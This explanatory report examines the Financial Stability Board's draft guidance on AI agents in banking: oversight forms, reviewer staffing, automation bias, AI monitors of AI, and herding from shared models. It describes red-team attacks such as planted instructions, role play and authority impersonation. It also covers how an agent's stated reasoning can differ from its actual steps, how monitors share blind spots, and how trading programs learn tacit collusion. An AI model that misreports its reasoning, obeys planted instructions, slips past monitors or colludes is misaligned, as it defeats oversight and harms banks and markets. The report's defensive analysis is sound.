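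An audit trail can help the bank stop a fraud after one day instead of four weeks, but it cannot recover the money lost on the first day. The agent's account of its reasoning may also be wrong. In an annex, the Board mentions research showing that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another. The register, the email system and the payment system should therefore each keep their own logs, and the bank should treat the agent's explanation as a clue to check against them.

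The last control is hostile testing, or red-teaming, in which staff try to make the agent break its rules. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, shows how a bank could organize this. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote attacks for each weakness they identified and defined in advance what would count as success. Language models then produced many variants by changing the style, combining techniques and adapting the attacks to different financial products.

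The attacks in *FinVault* include planted instructions and attempts to talk a model out of its rules through role play or hypothetical questions. Others exploit the pressures of financial work, and an attacker may impersonate someone in authority or appeal to the agent's apparent sympathy. The supplier agent might receive an email from someone posing as the finance director who demands an immediate payment, or from a supplier who claims that its staff will go without wages. Fraudsters have long used these tricks on human clerks, and a bank's fraud team could write dozens of examples in an afternoon.

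Hostile tests can expose weaknesses that lead to any of the risks on the Board's list, but they cover only the attacks the testers try. The bank has to repeat the tests after launch because a new version of the language model, a new tool or a newly connected agent can change how the supplier agent behaves.

### The draft's own examples: no payments until the tests are done

The annexes to the June draft describe two hypothetical firms that are starting to use agents, and neither lets them handle money. The first, mentioned earlier, bars its agent from financial transactions until the firm has done more testing, which includes trying to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. The second tries out a few agents on simple operational tasks and keeps them away from financial accounts, customers, and legal or regulatory compliance work.

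The second firm's staff run the full range of permitted tasks repeatedly and at different times to find out whether performance varies. They also test whether they can force the agent into forbidden actions, such as trying to access financial accounts. The Board adds that a firm could give an agent regular checklists and investigate when the agent fails to follow them. After launch, both firms check a sample of the agent's work.

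The caution in these examples has little downside when an agent's tasks are simple, but the examples are less helpful to a bank whose agent exists to make payments. The first firm's ban lasts until "further testing is conducted", and the Board does not say what result would justify lifting it. The second firm's limits have no stated end. The Board presumably left this open because firms differ, but every bank that follows the examples will have to decide what test results are good enough to lift its restrictions.

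Statistics can help with the choice. If the agent completes *n* independent steps without an error, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1% per step, the bank needs about 3,000 steps without an error, which the supplier agent would complete in ten working days. But as the earlier table shows, a rate of 0.1% still gives a 26% chance of an error each day. To be equally confident that fewer than one day in a hundred will have an error, the bank needs about 300 working days without one, which is more than a year.

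By the same arithmetic, even an agent that passed all 48 banking tasks in the 2025 experiment could have a true failure rate of up to about 6% on similar tasks. Tests of that size are useful for comparing models and defenses, but they are far too small to show that an agent can safely pay thousands of invoices.

The bank can test the agent without waiting a year. It already knows the correct payment for every past invoice, so it can run those invoices through the agent in a test system that moves no money. Old invoices are a good test of ordinary errors but a poor test of attacks, because criminals wrote the fraudulent ones to fool a clerk rather than an AI agent. After this test, the bank could let the agent pay small bills from long-standing suppliers and raise the limits in stages, which fits the Board's advice on supervised experiments and pilot phases.

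## Human oversight of agents that act faster than people can check

As a bank raises an agent's limits and adds more agents, its staff can check a smaller share of what the agents do. In its June draft, the FSB calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as their use grows, and warns that an agent may depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in. Yet the draft also relies on people to approve an agent's riskiest actions and largest payments.

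The two positions are compatible if people approve only a small part of what agents do. Protection then depends on how well the bank chooses which actions to send to a person and how well that person checks them. The Board is also wary about the quality of those checks, and it lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception about AI.

According to the Board, effective oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A staff member who checks an agent's actions may see that a payment is wrong but need a manager's permission to block it. That reviewer has the ability to intervene but not the authority. If the bank also judges the reviewer by the number of payments released per day, the incentive is missing too.

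### Six forms of human oversight

The June draft describes six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine.

| Form | How it works | Banking example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision before it takes effect | Fraud analysts approve each rule that Commonwealth Bank's agent drafts |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when needed | A chatbot answers routine questions, and staff take over when a customer becomes frustrated |
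| Human-in-command | People set an agent's autonomy and limits but do not approve each action | Managers decide which suppliers an agent may pay, and how much per day |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor other systems | Software scans an agent's payments and alerts staff when errors increase |
| Kill switch | People can stop or restrict a system | A trading desk shuts down an algorithm that is placing faulty orders |
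| Contestability | People affected by a decision can appeal to a person | An applicant asks a loan officer to reconsider a refusal |

The Board suggests human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed. Commonwealth Bank can use it because an analyst approves a fraud rule once, and the rule then applies to millions of payments. Analysts could not approve each of the bank's 20 million daily payments.

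For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the Board points to human-in-command oversight, in which people make a few decisions that govern a large number of actions. This works well at high volume, but a badly chosen limit affects every action until someone changes it.

The draft includes kill switches that gradually hand work from the system back to people instead of turning everything off. For example, a bank could withdraw an agent's permission to send payments but still let it prepare them. Any switch that a person operates takes time to use. If agents take 10,000 actions an hour and staff need five minutes to understand an alert and respond, the agents will take about 830 more actions before they stop.

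Allowing people to contest decisions corrects mistakes only after the fact, and only those that somebody has a reason to report. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused may appeal, but one who received a loan they cannot afford probably won't. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes.

The Board also suggests that firms define triggers for moving between forms of oversight. A bank might normally have staff check its supplier agent once a day, then require approval of every payment for a week if the error rate doubled.

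### How many reviewers a bank would need

Consider a hypothetical bank whose agents take 10,000 actions an hour and whose reviewers can each check 30 an hour. Checking every action would require about 333 reviewers working at once. If the agents worked around the clock and each reviewer worked 40 hours a week, the bank would need to employ about 1,400 reviewers.

If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and the bank refers only the riskiest 1% to a person, four reviewers are enough to check the 100 referrals. But if 50 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the referral system catches 80% of those, the reviewers see 40 harmful actions an hour. The other ten take effect without review, so adding a fifth reviewer would not stop them.

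The bank can reduce the number by referring more actions. The next table assumes that the referral system catches 90% of harmful actions if it refers 2% of all actions, and 98% if it refers 10%.

| Share of actions referred | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions missed per hour | Share of referred actions that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| 2% | 7 | 5 | 78% |
| 10% | 34 | 1 | 95% |
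| 100% | about 333 | 0 | 99.5% |

Moving from 1% to 2% takes three more reviewers and brings five more harmful actions an hour to their attention. Moving from 2% to 10% takes another 27 reviewers and adds only four. Whether those 27 salaries are justified depends on the type of harmful action, because stopping four large payments to criminals an hour would be worth the money but stopping four duplicate reminders would not.

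The Board gives a low confidence score as one reason for a person to step in, which makes sense for a chatbot but is inadequate on its own for payments. The trigger for human review should take account of the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of an error. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of sending a customer the same reminder twice, which would cost the bank $5, for an expected loss of $1. A payment of $500,000 with a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong account has an expected loss of $500. If the bank referred actions to a person only when the agent was unsure, it would refer the reminder and let the payment through.

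*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a broader trigger for human review, covering actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. The October guidance similarly calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to Reuters.

The bank also needs a way to detect the ten harmful actions that its trigger misses. One additional reviewer could check 30 randomly chosen actions an hour from the 9,900 that nobody else sees, and would find a harmful one about every 33 hours. That is far too slow to prevent harm, but after a few months the bank would have a reasonable estimate of how many harmful actions the trigger misses.

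Reviewers who keep up on average can still fall behind in busy hours. Four reviewers can handle 120 actions an hour, only 20 more than usual. If a system failure caused the agents to refer 300 actions in one hour, 180 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the reviewers would need nine more hours to clear them even if referrals returned to normal. During that time they would be under pressure to hurry. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can suffer when approval requests become too frequent or time-pressured. A bank can track how long requests have been waiting and pause its less important agents when the queue grows, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests.

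The amount of human review a bank needs also depends on which agent it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first system needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second needed 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it gave better signals about which of its outputs were wrong. The invented bank would need 131 reviewers for the first system and 99 for the second, and 76% reliability would still be far too low for payments.

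### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Reviewers may not stop every harmful action they see, although the example has so far assumed that they do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without thinking critically about it. The Board calls one sign of this "rubber-stamping", when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

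Reviewers can understandably slip into approving actions without looking, because when the bank refers 10% of actions to them, 95% of those cases are harmless. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explores the same problem with a formal model in which people have less incentive to make an effort and stay attentive as the quality of the AI rises. A very good system and its reviewer can then produce worse results together than a mediocre system and its reviewer would. A wider trigger for referral could likewise bring more harmful actions to reviewers while making them less likely to notice each one.

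The Board's main remedy is to reward careful review by judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions. It also asks firms to track when people override the AI and to use the patterns they find to improve both the system and the review process. Firms should look into reviewers who approve everything and into frequent overrides, which may mean an agent's goals do not match the firm's.

Override rates are hard to interpret. At the 10% trigger, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of cases, but so might a careless reviewer who rejected a few at random. To tell the two reviewers apart, the bank has to know the right answer in some cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes adding actions known to be bad to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

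The bank would need a fair number of planted cases to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If it planted 20 in a month and the reviewer caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. With 80 planted cases and 48 caught, the interval would narrow to between 49% and 71%. The bank should also plant some unusual but harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

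The Board also says that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped design or develop it, so that they are more objective. A developer who spent a year on an agent may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work. But someone who didn't build the agent knows less about how it tends to fail. The Board partly addresses this by asking firms to train staff for the stage they are responsible for, and to design systems whose capabilities and limitations staff can understand.

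### Experiments on human review

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from lending. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's recommendations. The experiment varied whether they could see the main factors behind each recommendation.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the lending algorithm was already highly accurate, and that people improved the results by correcting its mistakes in a fairly small number of cases. They did this best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate, but not much more frequent. Together, people and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. However, too much disagreement made decisions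 worse, so a bank should not simply reward reviewers for disagreeing with the algorithm.

Two other field experiments in finance support the same conclusion. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, conducted at a large European savings bank, did not confirm the fear that a human banker would needlessly override good investment advice from AI.

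Reviewers did much worse at countering discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

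The difference from the loan experiment may arise because a reviewer can see contradictory reasons in a single case, while discrimination often shows only across many cases. Any one applicant could have been refused for legitimate reasons. A bank would probably catch more discrimination by comparing a month of decisions than by asking reviewers to examine each one more closely.

In all of these experiments, people judged one recommendation at a time. An agent's reviewer may have to judge a long series of steps, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for a user and lists its steps as it goes.

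In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

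The second study tested three ways to summarize an agent's finished work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A neat record of an agent's steps can therefore make errors easier to overlook, and many banks will probably show their reviewers such a record.

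For the third study, the researchers built a new display based on the checklist. Participants who used it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original display were.

The samples are too small for precise estimates, and the participants worked at a technology company and were not trained bank reviewers. The second study used GPT-4o, an old model. A newer agent would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a larger experiment that does support the general finding. The 36 people in it oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. A bank reviewer would make a similar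 mistake by checking that an invoice adds up without checking whose account number is on it.

The four reviewers in the invented bank see 40 harmful actions an hour. If they caught 65% of them, they would approve the other 14. If they caught 39%, they would approve about 24. Either way, they would let through more harmful actions than the ten that the trigger missed, so better review would help at least as much as a better trigger.

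Careful review also takes longer than the two minutes the example assumes. Participants using the checklist in the second study spent almost nine minutes on each task, including time spent thinking aloud. At that pace, the bank would need 15 reviewers for its 100 referred actions. Most payments are simpler to check than a web search, but two minutes may be too short for an action with a long history.

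Real workplaces may differ from all these experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or high-level theory. A bank reviewer has more experience than a volunteer and more to lose from a mistake, but also has to keep checking for months instead of an hour. A bank would learn more about its reviewers by planting test cases in its own queue than from any of these studies.

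Better review of results may not be enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who look only at an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors, and that testing before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. It concludes that people need to assess agents while the agents are working. The Board considers this kind of human monitoring impractical at scale, which is the main reason to consider using AI to do it.

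### AI that monitors other AI

AI can read every action in real time. The invented bank already depends on something like it, since software has to pick the riskiest 1% of 10,000 actions an hour. The Board says that effective monitoring may in some cases require another agent or a different form of AI. The Asian Banker says the Board recommends supplementing human oversight with AI, which is a little stronger than the draft's wording. The Asian Banker also reports that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which the organization calls "AI as a judge".

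Monitoring software must raise few false alarms to be useful. In the example with four reviewers, the software wrongly refers 60 of the 9,950 harmless actions, or 0.6%. If it wrongly referred 2% and still caught 40 harmful actions, reviewers would receive about 239 cases an hour, and the bank would need eight reviewers.

To catch the ten harmful actions that the first monitor misses each hour, the bank could add a second monitor that also detects 80% of harmful actions. If the two monitors' errors were independent, only two harmful actions an hour would get past both. If the second monitor missed exactly the same actions as the first, all ten would still get through. If both monitors missed five of the ten, and the second caught 80% of the other five, six would get through.

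An agent and its monitor may have the same blind spots for several reasons:

- They may use the same language model, or models with similar weaknesses. AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* cites research showing that language models tend to neglect information in the middle of long texts. An agent could overlook a warning halfway through a credit file, and a monitor reading the same file could miss it too.
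- They may read the same planted instruction. The response also cites attack wording that worked on models from different families, so buying the monitor from another supplier would not necessarily solve the problem.
- They may rely on the same false data. If a criminal has changed an account number in the supplier register, a monitor that consults the register will approve the payment.

Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that they are right. *CredWise* (2026), which describes an AI system for assessing credit risk, cites an earlier finding that automated judges can be consistent with each other without agreeing with human ratings. A bank should compare its monitor's judgments with those of experienced staff on a sample of cases the staff have examined carefully, and repeat the comparison when the model behind the agent or the monitor changes.

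The bank can also give the monitor different information about the work. A monitor that receives only amounts, times and account numbers might flag that an agent has paid 40 new accounts in a day, regardless of the invoices' contents. It would miss errors that appear only in the documents, so the bank would want it alongside a monitor that reads the text.

AI monitoring is worth having for actions that nobody would otherwise check, since even a flawed monitor catches some mistakes. It is a poor replacement for human approval of large or irreversible payments, because a mistake made by both the agent and the monitor could be very costly, and these payments are few enough for people to review.

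The Board says that the firm and the individuals in charge remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Board similarly suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Accountability cannot stop a bad payment, but it gives someone a reason to prevent the next one, provided they had some control over the outcome. It would be unfair to blame one of the four reviewers for an action that the trigger never referred to them. The bank can reasonably hold a manager responsible for choosing the 1% trigger, setting the number of reviewers and ignoring signs that the trigger missed too much. The Board suggests that firms document who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, which would make it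 harder for people to blame the software afterward.

### Skills that staff no longer practice

Reviewers need to know what good work looks like, and they may lose that knowledge as agents take over the work. AI Standards Lab raised this objection to two of the Board's practices. Practice 10 assumes that a firm will have people capable of meaningful oversight. Under Practice 12, firms should keep the ability to provide a service manually if the AI fails. In the Lab's view, using AI may erode both abilities.

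Its main evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study at several medical centers followed experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After three months of routine work with AI that points out possible growths, the doctors' detection rate without AI had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so other changes during those months could explain part of the fall. Spotting growths also differs from judging loans, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a bank.

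The Lab also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey cannot show which caused the other, but it is plausible that relying on AI would make bank staff less able to check its work. A clerk who has not matched an invoice to an order by hand for two years will probably be slower at it, and may no longer remember which suppliers tend to send duplicates.

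Many junior staff learn to judge credit proposals by preparing dozens of simple ones, and agents are likely to take over the simple ones first. A bank with enough capable reviewers today could therefore have too few in ten years, even if no individual loses any skill.

The Lab recommends regularly testing how well staff work without AI, much as firms already monitor their models, and requiring firms to show that their manual fallback works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people make a share of decisions themselves. This keeps reviewers in practice, and their decisions can serve as training data for the AI. If staff processed three of the supplier agent's 30 daily invoices by hand, the bank would lose only a tenth of the time the agent saves.

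The bank with 10,000 actions an hour could not make a full manual fallback possible through practice alone, because it would need about 333 people just to check that many actions and more to carry them out. Before it uses a kill switch on those agents, the bank has to know which services its staff can keep running by hand and which will have to stop.

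## Many banks relying on the same few AI models

The limits described so far protect a bank from its own agents but may not protect the financial system, because many banks could each stay within sensible limits and still make the same mistake at the same time. In its June draft, the FSB warns that firms relying on common models, data or infrastructure may behave alike. This can cause herding, in which many firms make the same trade or decision at once. The Board lists this risk under dependence on suppliers, along with the failure of a company whose services many firms need. The two risks have different causes, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

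### How small sales become a market fall

Suppose 20 banks each run an agent that trades the same bonds, and a news report suggests that the bonds' issuer may miss a payment. If the agents use different models and sources, they will probably respond differently. Say nine sell $100 million of bonds each, six buy $100 million each and five do nothing, so net sales are $300 million. If every $1 billion of net sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by 0.3%.

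Now suppose the agents all run on a few similar language models and read the same news service. All 20 classify the report as serious and sell. Net sales are $2 billion, and the price falls by 2%. Each bank has sold only $100 million, which may be well within its limits.

The fall then causes more selling. Some banks bought their bonds with borrowed money, and their lenders demand more collateral as the bonds lose value. Other banks have told their agents to sell once losses reach a set level. If the banks together sell $500 million more for every 1% fall, the first 2% fall leads to further falls of 1%, 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%.

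| Further sales for each 1% fall | Total fall if the agents disagree | Total fall if all 20 sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.6% | 4% |
| $800 million | 1.5% | 10% |

At $1 billion for each 1%, every round of selling would be as large as the one before, and the price would keep falling until other buyers stepped in.

A rule to sell after a loss is a prudent guardrail for a single bank, but here it deepens the fall for everyone. Kill switches could also make things worse, because if many banks turned off their agents in the same minute, the agents that might have bought the bonds would stop too.

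### When a shared supplier fails

A supplier's failure can hurt many banks even if their agents make different decisions. If the 20 banks' agents all run in one company's data centers, a fault there could stop them all, even if each bank uses a different model. The June draft describes concentration among providers of cloud computing, hardware and AI models, and notes that some companies provide more than one of these. Parts of the supply chain are also concentrated geographically, so a natural disaster could disrupt many firms.

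A backup supplier protects well against an outage but does little to protect against simultaneous selling if its model responds to news in the same way as the main supplier's.

A faulty update could cause either problem. The Board warns that suppliers may change a model without adequate notice, which it treats as a lack of transparency. AI Standards Lab adds that one flawed update could reach hundreds of firms at once, and compares this to the 2024 failure caused by the security company CrowdStrike. An outage would be obvious, but a model that had become slightly too pessimistic about bonds would keep working, and each bank might take days to notice.

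### Experiments on following the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. They count a trader as herding only if the trader ignores private information to follow the market, which is a narrower definition than the Board's.

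In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. In the simpler version, everyone knows that the value has changed, and traders do best by following their own signals. The professionals followed theirs in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%.

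In a harder version, the value changes only 15% of the time. Traders who receive a signal know that the value has changed, but whoever sets the price does not, so the price responds too slowly to earlier trades and following the crowd can be profitable. Hansen and Lee also ran this version with models that had detailed guidance on maximizing profit.

| Share of decisions in the harder version | Human professionals | Language models | Models with guidance |
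|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The unguided models' independence came partly from a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, reasoned that a bad signal would make the asset worth 30, so it should sell. Given the earlier trades as well, the correct value was 83, so it should have bought. A trading firm would want its agents to avoid this mistake, but the guidance that corrected it also made the models herd. Hansen and Lee think such detailed guidance would be hard to give outside a laboratory, though.

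They then simulated 100 rounds of trading based on these results. With guided models, the price usually reached the true value faster than with unguided models or people. But in a few runs the early traders had wrong signals, the others followed them, and the price ended up almost 100 points from the true value. Such a market would work better than today's on most days but occasionally fail badly.

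The models were also sensitive to color. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 51% of the time when the researchers swapped the colors. After the swap, a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Banks whose agents share a quirk like this could all misread the same unusual announcement. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much the same with either coloring, so newer models may have fewer such quirks.

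The experiment differs most from a real market in its use of private signals. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public. The 20 agents in the bond example sell together because each trusts its own reading of the same report, not because they copy each other. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that if traders use AI to interpret news, their signals could become more alike and markets more correlated. Their experiment is good evidence that these four models did not copy other traders by default, but it provides little evidence about what happens when all the traders read the same news.

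### Better models that make the same mistakes

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation more directly by giving seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. What remained included reactions to recent price movements and analysts' opinions. These reactions were more alike between more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company.

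Relying on the same few models matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but shared ones do not. Suppose the reactions of *n* models each have variance *v*, and the average correlation between pairs of reactions is *r*. The variance of their average is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *vr*. Adding models shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves *vr* unchanged.

Ross and colleagues measured *v* at 0.021 and *vr* at 0.010. The formula then gives the average of ten such models a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent models. Even a thousand such models would cancel out mistakes only about as well as two independent ones. The link between capability and similarity is tentative, though, because the sample has only seven models and the same models appear in many of the pairs.

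The researchers also put language models into a simulated market with one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models received a rough estimate of it. As models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When models made up the whole market, the price was off by an average of 1.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. Agreement among agents can therefore make a market steadier if their information is accurate.

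When the information was false, the result reversed and the price became less accurate as more models took part. In every round, each model received eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When models had replaced all the random traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, pushed the price toward the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

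This test was severe because every comment contained the same instruction, to trade on the lower estimate, while real commentary is usually mixed. Each market also contained only one kind of language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better. But a criminal could try to create similar conditions by planting the same false story with several news services.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

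Traders can also harm a market by jointly limiting their trades. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates trading programs that learn by trial and error, a simpler kind of AI than language models. Each program knows what an asset is worth and chooses how much to trade. Large trades push the price toward the true value, which leaves less profit on each unit. The programs would earn more as a group if they all traded cautiously, but any one of them could gain for a while by trading more.

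The programs learned to trade cautiously without communicating. When there was little random trading, the price showed whether anyone had traded aggressively. After a large price movement, all the programs traded aggressively for a time, which cut everyone's profits, and then returned to caution. This punished aggressive trading, although nobody had designed it to.

When random trading hid what the other programs were doing, the programs often became cautious through bad luck, which has a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose a program values aggressive trades at 10 and cautious ones at 7, and gives each new result a weight of 10%. One unlucky loss of 30 lowers its estimate for aggressive trades to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Because this is below 7, the program switches to cautious trades and rarely makes the aggressive ones that would correct the estimate. A lucky gain of 50 would raise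 the estimate to 14, but the program would then keep trading aggressively, and ordinary results would bring the estimate back down.

In both cases, prices became less accurate and the market became less liquid, meaning each trade moved the price more. In the example of the 20 banks, the same $2 billion of sales would cause a larger price fall in a less liquid market.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling this collusion because the researchers say there was no agreement or intent. The objection matters legally because, as Dou and colleagues note, competition law enforcement focuses on communication and shared intent. But other investors get the same bad prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

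Evidence that language models collude is weaker. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey, describes simulated markets in which sellers run by language models colluded more when they could talk to each other, and some models colluded more than others. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found no sign of cooperation or punishment in what its language-model traders wrote. However, some small models the researchers trained learned to respond to price cuts, which can sustain collusion between copies of the same model. The paper warns against concluding that language models cannot collude or that trading systems already in use are safe.

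### From the laboratory to real markets

Other experiments have produced conflicting results even on whether language models price assets well. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed near the true value, but the models' final results were more alike than people's usually are. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of language models were worse than markets of people at settling on the competitive price. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models shared human investors' habit of expecting recent price trends to continue. It also found that instructions could change such habits considerably, so a bank's instructions to its agent may matter as much as the model it buys. These studies used different market rules, models and instructions, so none of them gives a general answer.

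None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, had applied existing measures of herding to agents' live trading. The June draft found little evidence of fully autonomous trading by generative AI, so there may be little to measure yet.

The later stages of a market fall are better documented, because they can happen without language models. Ross and colleagues recall that in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, says that during a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, simultaneous selling by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion of forced sales within an hour. These events show that automated selling can trigger further selling. It is still uncertain whether agents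 would start such falls more often than older programs or people do.

### Supplier records, exit plans and joint exercises

Practice 12 in the June draft offers several protections against dependence on suppliers. Under it, firms record which AI suppliers they use and which companies those suppliers rely on. A bank could learn from this record that its main model and its backup run in the same data centers. Firms also ask suppliers how they would cope with problems such as a severe shortage of hardware or energy.

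For important and high-risk uses, firms prepare an exit plan, which may involve another supplier or a return to manual work. They also make sure they can retrieve their data in a form a new supplier can use. If a supplier reveals too little about its system, a firm can test it more, start with minor uses, supervise it more closely or not buy it. Some large banks already write notification clauses into their contracts and read suppliers' release notes to find new AI features they have not approved.

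These measures would help a single bank whose supplier failed. They may work less well if 20 banks lost the same supplier on the same day, because all 20 might turn to the same alternative and overwhelm it. A bank that automates thousands of actions an hour would find it difficult to do them manually, especially if its staff were out of practice.

Joint exercises could expose this problem. For example, 20 banks could discover that their exit plans all rely on the same backup, whereas a bank that tested its plan alone would probably conclude that it worked. The Board suggests that firms explore exercises with their AI suppliers and the rest of the sector. In some countries, the authorities also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical.

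Little in practice 12 would stop the 20 agents from selling together. Even if every bank had a complete list of suppliers, a tested exit plan and a good contract, all the agents could still interpret the report about the bonds in the same way.

### Risks that no single firm can see

AI Standards Lab argues in its response to the draft that systems from different suppliers do not necessarily fail in different ways. It cites research in which pricing programs learned separately to charge more than competitive prices. Results from Dou and colleagues extend this concern to financial markets, and results from Ross and colleagues suggest that language models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

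Using a variety of models can still help. In the simpler version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, the share of decisions in which a model followed its own signal ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Meta's Llama 3, so banks using those two models would often have acted differently. The Lab argues that a bank cannot assume such a difference just because its models come from different suppliers.

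The same problem can arise in lending. The Lab cites a 2021 paper in which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found that decisions can get worse overall when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one available to each user. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10% of sound small businesses. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only 0.1% of sound businesses. If they use the same model and data, the figure could be 10%. A bank that checked only its own results would see no difference, because its error rate is the same in both cases.

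The Lab concludes that controls inside a single firm cannot detect such risks, and that monitoring for them may belong with supervisors. Better Markets similarly calls firm-level practices "necessary but not sufficient". It adds that firms have little incentive to manage a risk that mostly harms others. The bank in the bond example has no reason to hold back its $100 million sale, because doing so would barely affect the price.

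Better Markets also worries about concentration in the AI industry. A few AI companies now make up a significant share of major stock indices, which exposes ordinary savers to them. The group warns that spending on AI could crowd out lending to other businesses, and that AI could help the largest banks grow at the expense of small ones, making the financial system less varied. A collapse in AI shares could hurt savers and weaken banks' suppliers at the same time, even if every agent worked perfectly. Better Markets accepts that the sound practices cannot solve the problems of the wider AI boom, but it wants the Board to acknowledge those problems.

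So far, the Board has mostly responded to these risks by monitoring them, as described in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. Better Markets asked the Board to update that report with a focus on the concentration of models, data and suppliers across the financial system.

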